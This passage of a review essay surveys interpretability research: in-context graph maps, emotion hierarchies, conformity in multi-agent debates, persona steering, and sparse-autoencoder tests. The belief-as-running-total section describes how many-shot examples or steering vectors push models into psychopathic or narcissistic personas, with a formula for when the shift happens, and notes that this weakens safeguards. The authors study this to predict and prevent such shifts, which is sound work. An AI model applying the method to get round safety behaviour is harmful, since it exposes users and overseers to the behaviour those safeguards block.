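Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, conclude that both mechanisms operate. They gave Llama prompts that mixed stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When the amounts were equal, Llama's activity contained both maps, in separate directions. They would expect copying to produce a single blend instead. They then took pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended on the same word, and transplanted the activity at that word from one prompt to the other. On a scale where 1 means the model's preference switched completely to the other graph, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.99 at layer 30. Adding one general "grid minus ring" vector had an effect of 0.45, and control vectors had almost none.

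The figure of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because two layers before the end a model's activity already contains most of its answer, regardless of how the model reached it. The transplant also favored links that had never appeared in the receiving prompt, which the researchers take as evidence against pure copying. But the transplanted activity came from a 1,400-word walk on the other graph, where those links had probably appeared, so the model could have copied them from there. The normalized energy also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the ring took shape, although a better map should lower it. The steering result is more convincing. It shows that a single direction carries information about which graph the prompt came from and influences the answer.

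### Whether a model can use its map

A person who had worked out the grid could answer new questions about it, such as which word lies two steps below "apple". Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether language models could use the grid too, with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2. They found the maps in these models as well, and the models did well when they only had to continue a walk. But when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, the models struggled, even though the map was just as clear. We would expect an induction circuit to fail this way, because it looks up the word it has just read, and here a few formatting markers separated the walk from the reply.

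In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk, then examples of a rule such as "two steps down", which the model had to apply to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, models were about 40 percent accurate. For the one-step rule, guessing any neighbor seen in the walk would score about 30 percent. When Lepori and colleagues gave the coordinates of each word in the prompt, some models exceeded 75 percent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The researchers call the learned maps largely "inert". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

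Four other groups or individuals have found the map in three families of models, so the original paper's central observation has held up well. The falling energy remains a valid description, though two of the authors no longer treat it as the cause. The claim that the reorganization "allows the model to perform well" has not held up as stated, because copying explains most of the accuracy, and the experiments that point to a separate role for the map have not fully separated its effect from that of copying. There is also little evidence that these models can use the map for other purposes. All of these findings concern a task that copying can solve, and the results might differ for a task that it cannot. The percolation idea remains untested.

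### How models group emotions

Okawa's two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning study models' outputs rather than their internal activity. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the emotion wheel, a scheme from psychology in which broad emotions such as joy branch into narrower ones such as optimism. The team had GPT-4o write 5,000 short situations, added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each, and recorded the probability that a Llama model gave to each of 135 emotion words as the next word.

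For every pair of words, they multiplied the two probabilities in each situation and added up the products. The resulting score, *C*ₐᵦ, is high when a model tends to offer both words for the same situations. Word *a* becomes a child of word *b*, meaning a kind of *b*, if *C*ₐᵦ is more than a chosen share of *a*'s total score over all words, and is a smaller share of *b*'s total than of *a*'s. Suppose optimism has a total of 10, joy has a total of 40, and the pair scores 4. That score is 40 percent of optimism's total and 10 percent of joy's, so with a threshold of 30 percent, optimism becomes a child of joy.

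GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced no meaningful tree. Llama 3.1 produced larger and deeper trees as its size increased from 8 to 70 to 405 billion weights, and the branches resembled the groups in the emotion wheel. But since both shares have the same numerator, the second condition only requires that the parent have the larger total. A word that a model uses often will tend to become a parent, whether or not its meaning is broader. The trees are therefore better evidence of which words a model treats as interchangeable than of which emotions it ranks above others.

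The team also asked the 405-billion-parameter model to name emotions in 2,700 longer scenarios, 20 for each emotion word. It chose the exact word 15.2 percent of the time and the right one of six broad groups 87.1 percent of the time. Accuracy fell when the prompt told it to answer as a woman, a Black person, or someone with a low income or little education. When told to answer as a physically disabled person, it labeled 26.5 percent of the scenarios "frustration". A study of 60 people found some of the same errors. Black participants, like the Black persona, more often read fear as anger, and women more often read anger as fear. But only 16 participants were Black, and participants had to choose from six words.

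Okawa and colleagues did not alter any tree to see whether a model's recognition of emotions changed with it. In an experiment closer to a causal test, a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on negotiation and persuasion recognized surprise in 33.3 percent of cases, against 20.0 percent for the original. They suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it, like surprise, depends on prediction errors. But the test used only 20 scenarios for each of three surprise words, so the gain amounts to eight scenarios out of 60, and practice with social conversations could explain it just as well.

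### When models agree too easily

Okawa studied debates in which several copies of a model answered a question independently, saw one another's answers, and revised their own over several rounds. In one task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano chose investments. In another, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. Okawa varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Below about 0.5, the groups settled within a round or two on American stocks or on their own model's answers, and their performance fell. Higher temperatures made the groups more resistant to this.

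In the magnet equation that she adapted, each atom tends to line up with its neighbors while heat disturbs them. For a choice between two options, scored +1 and −1, let *m* be the group's average. Leaving out random fluctuations, the next round's average is

*m*′ = tanh[(*λzm* + *h*)/*T*]

where *λ* is how strongly an agent conforms, *z* is how many others it sees, *h* is its own leaning and *T* is the temperature. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1 and barely changes small numbers. If the agents have no leaning of their own, a small majority is therefore multiplied by about *λz*/*T* each round. When that ratio is 2, an average of 0.1 grows to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 in five rounds. When it is ½, the majority fades away. The threshold is at 1, though in small groups the change is gradual.

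Okawa tested this on 11 models with questions that have no right answer, such as whether to choose the letter O or I, or whether Jane or John should do a job. As the theory predicts, agreement weakened when each agent saw fewer of the others. Mixing models also helped by narrowing the range of group averages. Groups of three identical agents ended with averages between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the bias she added, while groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. In the investment and judging tasks, giving agents different temperatures reduced bias and improved performance.

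These experiments show that the settings affect the outcome, but temperature alone is an ambiguous test of conformity. At a low temperature, copies of one model with the same leaning would agree even if they never saw one another's answers. The growth of bias from round to round and the effect of hiding some answers are better evidence that the agents influence each other. But when Okawa fitted the equation to the debates about Jane and John, the GPT models had negative conformity, which would mean that they move away from the majority. GPT-4.1 Nano still reached a strong consensus on that task, so for some models, consensus may come more from a shared leaning than from group pressure.

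## Mathematical models of belief and tests of interpretability tools

The dispute about the grid of words was over which procedure a language model uses to continue a random walk, but a model may use more than one. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found that a small network mixes several procedures, and that the mix depends on the training data, training time and prompt length.

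### Four ways to continue a sequence

Park and Lubana devised the experiment independently, then combined their work. It uses Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The team generated between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten symbols and its own table of probabilities for moving from one symbol to the next. They then trained a two-layer language model on sequences of 512 symbols. Each sequence came from a single chain but had no label identifying it. They tested the model on sequences from the same chains and from new ones.

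A model can approach this task by retrieval, working out which training chains probably produced the prompt and using their tables. Suppose 7 follows 3 with probability 0.4 in chain A and 0.1 in chain B. Each time 7 follows 3 in the prompt, the odds of A over B quadruple, so three such pairs multiply them by 64.

The alternative is inference, in which the model ignores the training chains and counts what happens in the prompt. Its estimate of the probability that 7 follows 3 is then

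(1 + times that 7 followed 3) / (10 + times that 3 appeared).

If 3 appeared 20 times and 7 followed it nine times, the estimate is (9 + 1)/(20 + 10), or one third. The added 1 and 10 give a pair missing from the prompt a small probability. Retrieval and inference each have a cruder version that uses only how often each symbol appears, so there are four strategies in all.

At each stage of training, Park and colleagues fitted a weighted mix of the four strategies to the model's predictions. The fit was nearly perfect, with slightly larger errors when one strategy was replacing another.

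With few training chains, the model relied on retrieval. With more than about 64, it learned to count pairs, which works as well on new chains as on old ones, but this ability could be temporary. With exactly 64 chains, the model first counted single symbols, switched to pairs after roughly 600 training steps, and began to drift toward retrieval after about 1,000. Retrieval gave better predictions on the training chains, so training favored it, and the model got worse at new ones. In one test, the prompt repeated the sequence 0, 1, 2. A model that counted pairs continued the pattern perfectly, but after more training it followed the most similar training chain and was right only a third of the time. This competition between strategies offers an explanation for a 2023 finding by Aaditya Singh and colleagues that in-context learning can fade during training.

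The mix also changed with prompt length. In a model trained on 16 chains, predictions for a new chain first got worse as the prompt grew, then improved. With a short prompt, the model retrieved the closest training chain, and more symbols increased its confidence in that wrong choice. With ten symbols, the closest training chain is usually a worse predictor than the average of all 16. With a longer prompt, the model shifted toward counting.

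Larger models were more likely to memorize. With the same amount of computation, a network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains instead of 64 before it counted pairs.

A mix of four adjustable parts can fit many things, so the close fit alone is modest evidence. Stronger evidence is that the mixing weights, which the team fitted only on familiar chains, also predicted when the model would get better or worse on unfamiliar ones. The team also looked for the chains' tables in the weights of individual neurons. For a model trained on four chains, the average error was 0.09 for those chains and 0.17 for chains it had never seen. With 2,048 chains, the errors were almost equal, at 0.17 and 0.18, as expected if the model had stopped memorizing. The team gave Llama 3.1 similar sequences and found that its accuracy lay between that of counting symbols and counting pairs, but they did not break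 down its predictions by strategy.

### Belief as a running total

Bigelow and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to released language models, where nobody can list the training chains. They consider only two possibilities, such as that the model should answer like a narcissist or that it should answer normally. They define belief in the first as the logarithm of its odds, so zero means the two are equally likely and a negative number means normal answers are more likely. Evidence that multiplies the odds by a fixed factor therefore adds a fixed amount to the belief.

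The examples in the prompt supply evidence. In these experiments every example fits the new persona, so each should push the belief the same way. Earlier studies had found that later examples count for less than early ones, and the formula allows for this. Steering should shift the belief by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, as long as its vector points in the direction that represents the persona. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior, the belief that the model starts from. The full formula is

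belief = *b* + *am* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

where *b* is the starting belief, *m* the strength of steering, *a* the model's sensitivity to it, *N* the number of examples, *γ* the weight of the evidence and *α* how quickly further examples lose their force.

In the simplest case, *α* is zero and every example counts equally. If the starting belief is −4 and each example adds 0.5, the belief reaches zero after eight examples. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−belief)), which is about 2 percent at the start, 12 percent after four examples, 50 percent after eight and 88 percent after 12. A steering shift of +2 raises the starting belief to −2, so the belief reaches zero after four examples.

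When later examples count for less, steering saves more of them. If *α* is ½, evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. The same start of −4 then takes 64 examples to overcome, because 0.5 × √64 = 4, and the same shift of +2 cuts this to 16. In general, the turning point comes at

*N** = [−(*am* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−*α*)).

The main tests used five personas that models normally avoid, including psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the team asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The answer that fit the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model could not succeed by repeating one word. The team made each steering vector by subtracting the model's average activity on one set of contrasting examples from its average on the other. They tried 33 steering strengths and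 up to 128 examples, fitted the formula to the average answers, and checked it on strengths left out of the fit. They also tested more ordinary traits, such as an interest in science, and the financial news task with switched labels.

| Model and task | Correlation with held-out answers | Correlation for turning points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
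| Gemma 2 9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary traits | 0.87 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, switched labels | 0.96 | – |

The larger Llama adopted a persona after a few examples, while the smaller models often needed many more. Long prompts full of examples can weaken a model's safeguards, so Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting when a model's behavior will shift could make models safer.

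The formula works only for moderate steering. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected curve held for strengths between −3 and 3 on some personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on others. Well beyond these ranges, answers drifted toward an equal split between "yes" and "no", even when the prompt was full of examples. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in one small model, Phi-4 Mini, it had no clear effect. When the team scaled the vectors to the same length, those made from prompts with several examples steered less well than those made from a single question. The team has no explanation for this.

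These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the formula mainly had to fill small gaps between results used to fit it. The team estimated the formula's four parameters from a model's answers on the task, so it cannot be used to predict how many examples an untested persona will need.

A good fit also doesn't show that the network computes in this way. A language model gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a function that is itself S-shaped. Anything that changes the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" at a steady rate will therefore produce the curve the theory predicts, whether or not the network represents a belief. The finding that the effects of examples and steering add together is more informative, because the two act on the model in such different ways. To show that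 the network keeps a running total, researchers would need to find that total inside it and change it directly.

### Do sparse autoencoders find what controls a model?

Steering requires a direction that stands for a concept. Bigelow and colleagues chose the concept first and then calculated the direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions without naming the concepts in advance. It is a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of features and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list, as *Position* (2025) explains, whereas an SAE's list can be longer than the input, but only a few entries may differ from zero. Its training typically minimizes

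‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

where *x* is the model's activity, *z* the list of features and *D* the dictionary that turns features back into activity. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the features, which keeps most of them at zero.

Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, so that they can see what a model is processing and change it. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Menon, Krueger and colleagues, including Lubana as a joint first author, tested this by training small language models on three artificial languages whose rules they knew: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences.

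The SAEs found sensible features, including one active only on adjectives and another active only when an arithmetic expression needed exactly one more part to be complete. But success depended heavily on technical settings. The team replaced the English model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how often the model still wrote valid sentences. With one way of enforcing sparsity, it did so 92 percent of the time without normalization and 0.4 percent of the time with one form of normalization. With the penalty in the formula above, the best result was about 1 percent.

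Menon and colleagues then tested whether the features affected the model's output. They held the adjective feature at fixed values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, while the model generated sentences. The proportions of nouns, verbs and adjectives barely changed. Changing the arithmetic feature had no effect either, and in the examples they give, the model still completed each expression with the right number of parts. The model did not seem to use these features, even though they correlated with the concepts.

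To fix this, the team added a term to the SAE's training. It takes two words in the same sequence with similar features, blends the features in some proportion, and penalizes the SAE unless the model's output is the same blend of the two original outputs. With this term, raising the adjective feature made nouns more likely, as it should, since only a noun can follow an adjective in this language. Strong changes also made many sentences ungrammatical, though. The method found such features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but not for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and it failed in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues suggest that it tends to find features with a simple, nearly linear effect on the output. What can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, so the model's output must also depend on earlier words.

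*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared several SAE designs on the same English grammar. In every design except SpaDE, some features were active together across different parts of speech. A design's assumptions therefore affect which features it finds.

### Words that depend on earlier words

At Goodfire, Lubana examined one of those assumptions. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard SAEs treat successive words as independent. Training adds up a separate penalty for each word, which in Bayesian terms amounts to multiplying separate probabilities, as one does for independent events. The sum also implies that every word needs about the same number of features, wherever it comes in a text.

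Language models do not behave like this. Lubana and colleagues found that the activity for later words varied in more dimensions than for early ones, and that up to 80 percent of the variation at a given word could be reconstructed from the 500 words or word fragments before it. They argue that if a text requires more features than an SAE allows, the SAE will break a smooth pattern into pieces and give very different descriptions to nearly identical activity. But an assumption of independence does not force an SAE to describe successive words as unrelated, because the data can outweigh the assumption, so experiments are needed to determine how much harm it does.

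Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits the activity at each word into a part it predicts from earlier words and a new part. A standard SAE then describes only the new part. The team trained this tool and several SAEs on a billion samples of activity from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The tool and all but the weakest SAE design had similar reconstruction errors.

The differences appeared in texts where context matters. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear breaks between events, the predictable part was much more similar within an event than across events, while the SAEs mostly grouped words by spelling. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, grouping words by their SAE features gave the misleading reading, and the predictable part gave the correct one. In conversations, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's.

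Lubana and colleagues also repeated the graph-tracing experiment. The predictable part showed the hidden map clearly, while the SAEs showed it only partially. When the team replaced the last word's position on the map with another word's, the model's predictions changed as expected for four of nine words, but they never did so with the other tools.

The new tool has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the earlier words, while a standard SAE processes one word at a time. It builds the predictable part by averaging over earlier words. Averaging alone can produce smooth paths and clusters, and Arditi showed that mixing random vectors on a grid can even produce a map. The successful replacements are therefore stronger evidence than the pictures, but only four of the nine replacements succeeded.

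The researchers also note that the tool still assumes the new parts are independent of one another, and that they have not yet systematically tested whether changing its features changes what a model writes. In a late layer of Llama, the new part made up most of the description. They suggest that the assumptions behind SAEs may be right for late layers, where a model discards context it no longer needs, but not for earlier ones.

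### Steering one concept at a time

Even a feature that does affect the output may affect too much of it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025, with Lubana among the six authors) tested this on about 380,000 generated sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The team could vary how often labels coincided, for instance by making more of the science sentences positive. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activity of two released models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B.

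The SAEs did well by the usual measures. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features. Simple probes trained on the labels found the concepts better than the SAEs did, except when two labels almost always coincided.

The team then picked the feature that best tracked each concept, set it to five times its normal maximum, and measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in all the others. If steering toward the past tense changes the log-odds of past tense by 2 and those of the other concepts by 4 in total, the score is 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. But the total covers seven to nine other concepts, so the effect on any one of them could be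 fairly small.

Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other, and each had its own side effects. The additive result fits the belief formula, but the side effects raise a difficulty for how Bigelow and colleagues derived it, because they assume that the directions for different concepts hardly overlap. A vector meant to change one belief may change several, and testing one persona at a time would miss this.

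Mueller and colleagues recommend measuring several concepts whenever steering one, and training future tools directly for separate effects, though they did not build such a tool. Their main scores may understate what SAEs can do. Dana Arad, Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov had earlier found that the features that detect a concept are almost entirely different from those that control it, and that SAEs steer well if one selects the right features.

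### SAEs in use, and Goodfire's later research

These results are stronger evidence against using SAEs to control models than against using them to detect concepts. Menon's and Mueller's teams both found features that tracked known concepts well. Six days before listing *Priors in Time*, Lubana's employer, Goodfire, published an account of using SAE-based probes to detect personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten.

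Some claims made by supporters of SAEs are consistent with these tests. The subtitle of *Position*, "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns", is compatible with Mueller and colleagues' finding that probes are better when one already knows what to look for. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that SAEs effectively separate concepts that share the same neurons. Mueller and colleagues also found that SAEs separate concepts better than neurons do, but this did not give them selective control. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a more critical survey, suggests that some apparent disagreements in the field may come from differences in experimental settings. That is plausible here, since changing only the SAE design moved Mueller and colleagues' average selectivity on Pythia from 0.29 to 0.84.

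*Priors in Time* ends by suggesting that a feature is often better described as a curved surface than as a single direction. Goodfire has continued to work on this idea, and in May 2026 it published *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, led by Wurgaft, and *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, led by Bhalla. A manifold is such a curved surface, in any number of dimensions. The company's list names only the lead authors, so it does not show whether Lubana worked on either paper.
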